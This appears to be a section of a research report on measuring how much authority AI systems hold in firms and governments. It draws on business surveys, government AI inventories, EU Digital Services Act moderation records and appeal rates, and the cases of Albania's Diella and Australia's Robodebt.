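Figures for whole economies come from surveys of firms, because nobody can trace every approval in every company. Statistics offices ask large, representative samples of firms whether they use AI. Consultancies, technology companies and trade publications ask managers and engineers what they allow AI to do, which is more relevant to measuring control, but their samples are much smaller and less representative.

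### Official counts

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a pool of 1.2 million so that each business answers every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* quotes the question, which gave examples such as machine learning and virtual agents. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said yes. By late 2025 about 10% did, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

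The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Bureau began asking instead whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write job advertisements could correctly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. In the survey for 3 to 16 November, 17.3% of firms said yes. The new wording therefore added about 7 percentage points, more than all the growth of the previous two years, so the sudden rise that appears when the two series are joined reflects the changed question and not a surge in AI use.

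Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's analysis of the Bureau's data, puts the latest figure under the new wording at 24.6%, for 21 September to 4 October 2026. The figure was 17.3% eleven months earlier. Because the question stayed the same, this rise is a much better measure of growth than a comparison with figures from before the wording changed. Businesses had roughly predicted it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months.

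Large firms are more likely to use AI. In Willison's chart of the October data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Weighting by employment therefore gives a higher figure for AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of the Bureau's AI supplement for November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. The weighted figures are more useful for studying key societal functions because many of these functions depend on a few very large organisations.

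Short-term changes in the series are easy to misread. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large US companies. When Willison remade the chart a year later, use was rising steadily in every size group. He also reports that the Bureau has come into conflict with a September 2026 executive order on "Super Intelligence". If the Bureau adopted the order's vocabulary in its questionnaire, the change could break the series again.

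European figures show a similar rise. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use any of several listed AI technologies, such as text mining or speech recognition. About 13.5% did in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The OECD figures cited in the World Economic Forum article also reached about 20% in 2025, but they cover only the countries with available data, so part of their rise could come from changes in which countries reported.

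Other surveys find far more AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. St. Louis Fed economists who compared the BTOS with another survey attribute such differences mostly to measurement. Because reputable surveys differ by a factor of three or four, interpreting the private surveys of how much authority firms give AI calls for caution, since their questions vary even more.

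### Why use does not show authority

A bakery that asks a chatbot for slogans and an insurer that lets a model reject claims would both answer yes to the BTOS question, so their answers don't show whether a person or the AI makes the decisions. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% could come entirely from firms that, like the bakery, use AI without letting it make decisions.

The question can also miss authority that AI does have. A lender that buys credit scores from another company, as SCHUFA's clients did, might answer no because its own staff don't run any AI, even if the score determines most of its refusals. If a firm has used AI for years and now lets it act without approval, its answer is still yes, so the question doesn't capture the change.

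*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. That limits how many kinds of decision AI could be making in most of these firms. But even a firm that uses AI in only one function may have given it control over something important, such as which loans to approve.

### Surveys that ask about authority

Several private surveys in 2026 asked more directly what companies let AI do. The consulting and accounting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of organisations and could sign and execute contracts at 19%.

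Between April and June, IBM, also working with Oxford Economics, surveyed 1,667 executives in charge of their companies' AI. In *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), 48% said that agents start and carry out actions across workflows. IBM's survey of 2,000 chief executives earlier in the year came closer to measuring the share of decisions AI makes. *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026) reports their estimate that AI makes, without human intervention, 25% of operational decisions "where consistency and guardrails can be codified", and their expectation that it will make 48% by 2030.

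The research company Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million about five categories of AI. For each category, between 54% and 59% said the systems their teams used could either act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

The technology publication VentureBeat asked organisations whether they let AI agents make changes to live software with automated tests as the only check. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 75% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed some such changes in July or were working to allow them within a year. The figure for August was 56%.

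Other surveys found much tighter limits. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, surveyed over 1,300 business leaders in 25 countries. Only 10% let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and technology professionals, and 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention (Salivio, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, 2026). *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) found the tightest limits. It covered 60 technology executives at large US wholesalers, retailers and construction firms, and none of their companies fully allowed AI to act autonomously.

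| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 business and government leaders | Whether agents may make or approve material decisions | 41% yes | EconoTimes |
| IBM and Oxford Economics, AI executives | 1,667 executives responsible for AI | Whether agents start and carry out actions across workflows | 48% yes | IBM |
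| IBM and Oxford Economics, chief executives | 2,000 chief executives and equivalents | Share of codifiable operational decisions AI makes without people | 25% now, 48% expected by 2030 | IBM |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Whether their teams' AI can act without routine review or approval | 54% to 59%, by type of AI | Pogorelec |
| VentureBeat | Self-selected readers and panel members, 140 in August | Whether agents may make some live software changes without human review, now or within a year | 75% in July, 56% in August, of those with agents | Plumb |
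| TCS | Over 1,300 leaders in 25 countries | Whether agents decide in several functions without human approval | 10% yes | Sostav |
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and technologists | How often they let agents finish tasks without human intervention | 63% rarely or never | Salivio |
| PYMNTS | 60 technology executives at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion | What access agents have | No firm fully allows autonomous action | PYMNTS |

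### Why the answers differ

Much of the spread in survey results comes from the difference between asking whether AI has authority anywhere in a company and asking whether it has authority across much of it. Suppose every company has five business functions, and each function independently has a 10% chance of letting AI agents decide. About 41% of companies would then have at least one such function, but only 8% would have two or more. These figures are close to EY's 41% and TCS's 10%, although agents decide in only a tenth of all functions in the example. Real functions are not independent and five is an arbitrary number, but the example shows that the two survey results can be consistent.

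EY's wording is also open to interpretation. An agent that approves refunds above some threshold might count as making material decisions at one company but not at another. The narrower questions about transactions and contracts leave less to the respondent's judgment, and they got about half as many positive answers.

VentureBeat's headline figure of 56% includes organisations that did not yet let agents make unreviewed changes. Of the August organisations with agents, 32% already allowed some unreviewed changes, and another 24% were building towards it. The permission covered only specific low-risk agents or changes. When organisations without agents are included, 27% of the August respondents worked somewhere that already allowed such changes.

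Permission and practice also differ. EY asked leaders what their organisations allow, while Stack Overflow asked people who mostly work with software what they do. A company could let agents complete tasks alone while its engineers still check every result, and both the leader and the engineers would be answering truthfully. Practice can also be looser than policy. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of respondents believed that their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable, so a rule requiring approval may have little effect at those companies.

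Answers seem to vary with seniority even within one survey. Among VentureBeat's July respondents whose organisations used agents, 88% of those with the final say on buying AI said that their organisations allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. If these buyers made up 44% of agent-using respondents, as they did of the whole sample, the figure for everyone else was about 65%. The buyers may have known more about company plans, or they may have been more enthusiastic about what they had bought.

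Executives may not know what their companies' systems do. In a separate study of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that 70% thought teams were deploying technology faster than IT departments could track. Two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Executives in that position can describe company policy but can only guess how many agents are acting under it.

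Respondents also disagree about what AI is. Vanson Bourne's categories include robotic process automation, which usually means software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and data entries, and 56% said that theirs could act without routine review. Much of that software could have been acting alone for years before anyone bought an AI agent. IBM's class of codifiable decisions has the same problem, because older software might already have made the decisions that a company can reduce to rules. The chief executives' estimate also covers only codifiable operational decisions and leaves out strategic ones. If 40% of operational decisions were codifiable, the estimate would amount to 10% of all operational decisions.

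EY, IBM and TCS all sell services that help companies adopt or manage AI, so they benefit if readers believe that competitors are moving quickly or that controls are inadequate. EY's announcement of its own survey, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), leads with a finding that would encourage clients to buy help with controls. But commercial interest can't explain the whole spread, because TCS has the same interest and still found that only 10% of companies let agents decide across several functions.

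Small samples explain some of the extremes in the PYMNTS survey, which covered 60 firms across three industries. In it, 5% of retailers let agents carry out actions with human approval, and 15% of construction firms gave agents no access. These percentages would fit groups of about twenty, which would make them one retailer and three construction firms. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single percentage. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act. Yet the wholesalers used AI in 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked. This is probably the clearest case in any of the surveys of AI spreading widely through companies without gaining formal authority, though it may have gained some real authority, since these firms use it for research and analysis.

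### The fall from July to August

VentureBeat's figure fell from 75% to 56% in one month, which looks like companies withdrawing permissions they had given to agents. Over the same month, the share of agent-using organisations that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. If companies really were withdrawing permissions, that would be important evidence that delegation is reversible.

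Plumb considers whether a change in the sample explains the fall. People with the final say on purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. They were more permissive than the others, so this should have raised the figure, to about 77% if each group had answered as in July. Instead, the share fell from 88% to 61% among people with the final say and, on the same assumption as before, from about 65% to about 50% among everyone else. The change in seniority therefore cannot account for the drop.

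Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the 19-point fall if the July sample was of similar size. About 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations with agents, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly 9 points.

However, VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, who could have differed in industry, company size or experience with AI. Another result from the same survey suggests that they did. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, which is faster than companies usually adopt a tool, so at least part of the rise probably came from surveying different companies. Part of the fall in permissiveness could have the same cause.

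Even if the fall was real, companies may not have taken back any authority. The 75% in July combined companies that already allowed unreviewed changes with companies that planned to. If 32% already allowed them in July, as in August, and 43% planned to, then the fall came entirely from abandoned plans. If 51% already allowed them and 24% planned to, it came entirely from withdrawn permissions. Surveying the same companies twice, and asking separately about current permissions, would show whether any had withdrawn them.

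Companies have reason to be more careful. In the previous year, 61% of organisations that test AI before release had at least one agent or feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers. The August data are therefore reasonable evidence that companies are cautious about delegating to AI in future, but weak evidence that they are taking back tasks they have already delegated.

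### Delegation and control in the same companies

EY's survey is unusual in asking about control as well as delegation. Only 6% of respondents said they could monitor agents, detect problems and recover from them across most or all of their organisation's agents, which EY calls an "agentic chain of control". Since 41% let agents make or approve material decisions, at least 35% of organisations do so without all of these controls.

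That is less alarming than it may sound, because few organisations will meet a standard with several demanding parts. If 52% of organisations met each of three independent requirements, only 14% would meet all three. EY's respondents did better on single capabilities, with 52% using real-time oversight for most or all agents and 65% able to halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. The published totals don't show how many of the remaining 35% also delegate material decisions, which could be none or all of them. For measuring control, that overlap matters more than either total.

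Nearly all respondents (99%) reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or remediation. EY did not assess severity, so the figure combines trivial errors with serious ones. It suggests that agents made mistakes at almost every firm surveyed, but also that people exercised control by noticing those mistakes and responding to them. The survey could not capture mistakes that nobody noticed.

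Both EY and IBM found that organisations with stronger controls delegate more. Of EY's respondents with the full chain of control, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings the figures were 46% and 24%. In IBM's survey, executives whose organisations reported better results from AI were nearly four times as likely as the rest to say they could quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. Of these executives, 96% said that AI outputs can trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the rest.

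The pattern fits Turner and colleagues' result that delegation gives up little power when it is easy to reverse, but the evidence for the pattern is weaker than the size of these gaps suggests. EY's 6% is about 105 organisations. In IBM's high-performing group, 94% to 96% gave positive answers on several quite different topics, from autonomous actions to cancelling projects that senior people support. Such agreement may reflect well-run companies or people who tend to describe their own companies favourably. Neither survey tested whether anyone could stop an agent.

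Changing supplier is a harder form of reversal than pausing an agent, and companies appear less prepared for it. In the TCS survey, 90% said the ability to use different models and providers matters to their investment decisions, but only 7% had company-wide plans to keep operating during a change of AI provider. A bank without such a plan might be able to switch off one faulty agent within seconds but be unable to leave the vendor that supplies all its agents.

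### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the best-known argument that people will stay in charge as AI spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products across an economy. A better model can appear overnight, but companies still have to find reliable uses for it, retrain people and reorganise work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

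They also expect people and organisations to keep control, and more of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. They don't think a person has to watch every action, because audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic fail-safes are all forms of control. Companies have reasons to use these, since an unreliable system is bad for business.

The official data mostly support the claim about pace. Three years after the Census Bureau began asking, about three-quarters of US businesses still reported no recent use of AI. If use kept growing at the past year's rate, half of businesses would be using AI by around the end of 2029. That would be slow compared with progress in AI models, though much faster than electrification. Use is also shallow. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment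 or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They predicted a 1.4% gain in productivity and a 0.7% cut in employment over the next three.

The Bureau's own question on jobs gave similar results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok points out that the answers were much the same two years earlier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's implicit influence comes from the need for their labour. On this evidence, businesses still need that labour about as much as before.

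Some figures fit the argument less well. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who use agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year. AI use was higher in health care, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect caution, than in US business as a whole (27.6% against 24.6%). But the BTOS question covers a clinic that uses AI to schedule appointments as well as one that uses it to diagnose patients, so the health care figure is not a clear counterexample. Executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week could still use it for their most important decisions. Of the chief executives IBM surveyed, 64% were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input.

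People could lose control even if adoption is slow, because a company that delegates one function every five years can still lose the ability to take any of them back. The surveys give mixed evidence on whether people are keeping control. Developers surveyed by Stack Overflow and executives surveyed by PYMNTS describe the restricted access that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and 73% of the AI executives surveyed by IBM said their organisations had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable. But only 61% of those executives said that AI decision rights were clearly defined and consistently applied, and 37% of respondents to the Vanson Bourne survey said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

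Narayanan and Kapoor think competition punishes companies whose AI fails, while Kulveit and colleagues think it punishes companies that keep people involved. Executives report both pressures. In EY's survey, 64% of respondents with full controls named savings of time or cost on tasks as a leading benefit, compared with 39% of the others. Controls would be good for business if they caused those savings, but the survey can't show that they did. In IBM's survey, however, 75% of AI executives said governance, risk or compliance delays AI-driven action, and 71% believed their organisations risked falling behind competitors. Of Vanson Bourne's respondents, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects to stay competitive, and 91% of those same people said their company's approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needed to be more effective.

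## Public records of automated decisions by governments and online platforms

Survey answers depend on what managers know and are willing to disclose, but some governments require their agencies to list the AI systems they use. These agencies include offices that can refuse a benefit or demand money from a citizen. The European Union (EU) requires online platforms to file an entry each time they restrict a post, a product listing or an account, so the filings cover decisions about what people may publish to very large audiences.

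### Inventories of government systems

The United States publishes a yearly inventory of federal AI uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget released the 2025 edition in April 2026. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024.

The growth rate depends on which 2024 total is used as the base. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133, which seems to include entries that agencies added after the first release. From that base, the rise is 69%. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop, a publication on government technology, that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA, whose list had grown unusually fast.

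The inventory covers every stage of development, so many of the listed uses are not yet in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses. The number in regular operation must be lower, because the 1,818 includes pilots.

The high-impact class is the most useful part of the inventory for measuring control, because its definition is close to a definition of real authority. OMB defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Roughly 350 of the 2,133 uses in the 2024 inventory were in the equivalent class, which OMB then called rights-impacting or safety-impacting. FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in how they disclosed high-impact uses in the newer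 edition. Agencies have a reason to read the definition narrowly, because high-impact uses must meet minimum risk-management requirements. A low count could therefore mean that an agency delegates little to AI or that it is reluctant to apply the label.

The inventory also has gaps by design. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use off-the-shelf commercial products in certain ways without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. It exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from that certification. Earlier editions had unplanned gaps. When GAO, the audit office that works for the US Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies in 2023, it told 15 of them to add information the rules already required.

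Britain has published fewer records, but each contains more detail. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government bodies must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. Each record has a plain-language summary and a second tier of detail for experts, as Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes. The second tier covers how often staff use the tool, which decisions people make or review, what training they need and how someone can appeal. By the end of 2025, the government had published about 125 records, including records for all the in-scope tools it had identified in departments as of March. It had not done the same for the public bodies attached to those departments.

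The American inventory is nearly 29 times as long as the British one, but this is very weak evidence that American officials delegate more. The British standard excludes internal tools that don't affect the public, while the American inventory includes projects that have not been deployed.

The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022, covers algorithms whether or not they use AI. Each entry describes what the algorithm is for and has a field for human intervention, meaning how staff check the results and can change them. Ministries, municipalities and other bodies write their own entries, and no general law required them to do so when the register opened. A city with no entry for a welfare fraud algorithm may not have one, or may not have registered it.

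The British and Dutch records are better than the surveys at describing where a person enters the process, but they describe the official procedure, which shows only who has formal authority. The standard fields don't include an override rate or the results of tests in which officers had to catch planted mistakes.

A count of systems also doesn't measure the number of decisions. For example, a welfare agency might list ten uses of AI, nine that help staff search manuals and one that ranks two million claims a year for fraud checks. If the agency drops five of the search tools and lets the ranking system reject claims outright, its count of AI uses falls by half even though it has delegated far more to AI.

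### One entry per decision

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to send a statement of reasons to anyone whose content or account they restrict. The statement must say what the restriction is, which facts and rules it is based on, whether the platform used automated means, and how to seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, calls this the most developed existing record with prescribed content for individual decisions. Platforms also file a copy of each statement, without personal data, in a public database. For each decision, they report whether software detected the content and whether the decision itself was fully, partly or not automated.

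In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 statements that 367 platforms had filed over the previous 180 days. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, which is about 1.64 billion decisions, or 9 million a day. An inventory that listed systems instead of individual decisions might have summarised all of this in a few hundred lines.

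Most of these decisions are about product listings and are less weighty than the word "moderation" suggests. In a blog post, *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Maynard found that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements in the database, nearly all of them about listings that don't meet its rules. The European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page shows the same pattern in a small sample, where fifty consecutive entries from 23 June 2026 all came from Google Shopping or the marketplace AliExpress.

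The overall share therefore mostly reflects decisions about shopping. If Google Shopping filed 60% of all statements, a change of 10 percentage points in its own automated share would move the overall figure by 6 points. Based on the number of statements X (formerly Twitter) filed in the second half of 2025, a switch from no automated decisions to only automated ones on X would move the overall figure by about 0.006 points, too little to reveal a large change in who decides what people may say there.

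Data on individual platforms are more informative. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed for July to December 2025, and compares them with the summary reports that the same platforms must publish twice a year.

| Platform | Statements in the database | How the platform marked its decisions | Own-initiative actions in its summary report |
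|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | 259 million |
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | 172 million |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partly automated | 184 million |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost all not automated | 21 million |

TikTok reported about 154 million fully automated decisions, 91% of its total, while Facebook reported none. Together the two platforms filed 353 million statements, of which 44% were fully automated, a share far from either platform's own. The share for the whole database was almost exactly the same in the 180 days to early September 2026.

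### How far to trust the labels

Facebook's count of zero fully automated decisions is hard to believe, because Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) attributes 19.3 million of its 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU between January and June 2025, or 81%, to automation. Trujillo and his colleagues found the same conflict in the following six months, when Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked no statements as fully automated.

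They attribute several of the inconsistencies to platforms interpreting the same terms differently. Meta describes its AI as working with "appropriate oversight", so it might count any system that people supervise as only partly automated. If so, TikTok and Facebook could be running similar systems, and the gap between 91% and zero may come largely from how they define the terms.

Meta's summary report is more informative than its database entries because it breaks removals down by type of violation. Software made 99% of the removals for spam, but only 15% of those for bullying and harassment and 11% of those for violence and incitement. People at Meta therefore still made most of the removals in some of the categories where context matters most. Spam accounts for nearly half of all removals, and excluding it lowers the automated share from 81% to 66%.

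"Automated" also covers very different techniques. Meta lists limits on how fast an account can post, software that finds copies of material it has already banned, and AI that judges new material. The first two could have run long before modern AI, so even an accurate figure for the share of decisions that are automated would overstate how much judgment has passed to AI.

X has the opposite problem from TikTok. It reported making almost all its decisions without automation, yet it also reported making them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Its statements covered only content that someone had reported as illegal. The 21 million actions it took on its own initiative appear in its summary report but not in the database. YouTube's summary report likewise lists about 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database contains only 170,000,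 less than 1% of them.

Earlier research reached similar conclusions. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviews studies that found platforms met the formal requirements but left out optional details that would have made the data useful. In *Big data, small answers* (2025), Groesch, Birrer and colleagues found that the database falls short of its three legal objectives.

Even a correctly labelled entry gives outsiders little to check. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) records that TikTok removed a video or post in May for misinformation. The explanation repeats TikTok's general policy, and the database doesn't link to the removed content, so people outside TikTok can count the decision but can't judge whether it was right.

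TikTok's own figures, which use one company's definitions throughout, show a very high and nearly stable share of automated removals. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU, 93.8% of them without human review (Social Media Today (2026)). In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million, 94.1% of them automatically. Removals that involved a person therefore fell from about 6.9 million to 6.1 million. Over a longer period, TikTok cut its moderators for the EU by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the latest figure, which includes a small increase (Social Media Today (2026)).

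A rough calculation suggests that TikTok could restore human approval of removals. If the remaining moderators had to confirm all 104 million, each would review about 220 a day, or one about every two minutes, which would be gruelling but not absurd. But they couldn't find those 104 million among everything people upload, so TikTok would still depend on software to choose what they see.

### Appeals

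The DSA gives users a right to complain to the platform, and the results of these complaints provide something close to a published override rate. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

Platforms differ greatly in how often they reverse their decisions after complaints. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the summary reports for the second half of 2025, found that LinkedIn fully or partly reversed its decision in 69% of complaints, TikTok in 46%, Facebook in 30% and X in 6%. X reversed its decision in roughly a quarter of the complaints it resolved, but three-quarters of complaints never reached a decision,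 so its low overall figure doesn't show that it was usually right.

TikTok's 46% reversal rate can be consistent with its statement that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct, because the reversal rate covers only decisions that users contested. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 15.4 million TikTok complaints in that half-year; at 46%, that is about 7.1 million reversals. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative. If all the complaints were about those actions, users contested 6% of them and TikTok reversed under 3%.

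The 97.6% figure shows why a reversal rate among appeals is a poor estimate of the error rate among all decisions. It isn't the true accuracy, though, because users who don't complain may agree with the decision, may not have noticed it, or may not think complaining is worth the trouble. Human influence on outcomes was also limited, since the first decision was final for about 97 of every 100 actions.

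Software could also be making some of the reversals of automated decisions. The DSA forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions, but the Danish centre notes that readers can't tell from the reports whether people or algorithms review the complaints. Instagram's median handling time was 12 minutes, so people may be supervising some reversals only from a distance.

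Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Maynard found that these bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025 and that 85.5% went against the platform. Many of those rulings may result from platforms failing to take part. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of the largest such bodies, covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. When its staff saw the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases overall and in 52% of cases about removed content.

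Appeals Centre Europe's reviewers are people independent of the platform, and they look at the actual post. The centre has a recognised right to review platforms' decisions, but its rulings aren't binding, so it has little power to change them. It also doesn't consistently learn whether platforms have carried out its rulings. The number of disputes is very small compared with the 45 million complaints that platforms resolved internally over those six months.

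The Centre disagreed with platforms most often, in 63% of cases, about content that they had left up. Platforms don't file a statement of reasons when they leave something alone, or when their recommendation system picks one video over others. The database's billions of entries therefore leave out these choices, which give a platform agenda control over what its users see.

Not everything in the database should be attributed to AI, either. In the first half of 2025, 99% of the decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. Executives and policy staff wrote those terms and can rewrite them. They therefore keep control of the rules even where software applies them to nearly every post, while users have much less say over the rules or how they are applied.

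### A minister without a portfolio

In September 2025, Albania became the first country to name an AI system to its cabinet. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a digital avatar, as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, responsible for overseeing public procurement (EUISS, 2025). Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Semini's *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025) reports that the avatar gave a speech to parliament a week later defending its appointment.

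The ministerial title gave the AI less formal authority than the announcement implied. The presidential decree appointing the government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person remained answerable for the post. Opposition politicians said even this arrangement might be unconstitutional.

Diella's documented work was mostly clerical. It started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. By September it had helped to issue about 36,600 documents, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*. Issuing documents that citizens had asked for is a different sort of task from deciding who wins a public contract.

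Rama promised to move procurement decisions from ministries to Diella step by step. He later described a platform that would cover everything from market research to bids and contract monitoring, and SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency* reports a target of full digitalisation before 2030. Accounts of Diella up to May 2026 describe such plans but name no contract that it awarded. The best-documented dispute about Diella is the actor Anila Bisha's lawsuit against the government for using her face and voice without her consent, reported by Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*.

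On this evidence, Diella had a minister's title but no demonstrated real authority over public spending. If the procurement platform began to screen bids and officials chose only among those it passed, it would gain agenda control without another decree, even though a human still signed every contract. To detect this, Albania would have to publish, for each tender, who set the criteria, which bids the system excluded and whether officials departed from its ranking.

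Albania's government also planned to introduce 83 AI assistants by the end of 2026, each serving a member of parliament. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* lists their intended tasks, which include briefing members on proceedings they missed and suggesting responses during debates. The assistants are less conspicuous than the AI cabinet member but may deserve as much attention. Although they would have no title or vote, a member who relied on one would learn what happened in the chamber from its summary and might answer in its words.

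### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how much authority a government can give a simple calculation. People on certain benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their benefit fell as their earnings rose. To find people who had reported too little, the government took each person's yearly income figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights in which they had supposedly earned it, and compared the result with what they had reported.

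The method fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Spreading her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the calculation produces an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight on the benefit, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

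Before Robodebt, staff usually checked such discrepancies, for example by asking an employer for records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't, the government calculated a debt from the averaged figure. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The department, not the calculation, still had the legal power to raise a debt, and officials could have examined any case. In practice, the calculated debt stood unless the recipient managed to overturn it. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.73 billion of debts against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that money.

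Appeals did little to stop the use of averaging. From 2017, members of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in court or apply them to anyone else, so each successful appeal cancelled only one debt. Appeals on platforms have the same limitation. A user who wins a complaint gets a post back, but other users benefit only if the platform also corrects the system that removed it.

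Ministers and senior officials kept control of the scheme. They chose the method, ignored warnings about it, and abandoned it in November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. Authority over individual debts moved to the software, at the expense of the staff who used to check them and the people who had to pay. Because the calculation served the aims of ministers and senior officials, measuring only their control would have shown no loss.

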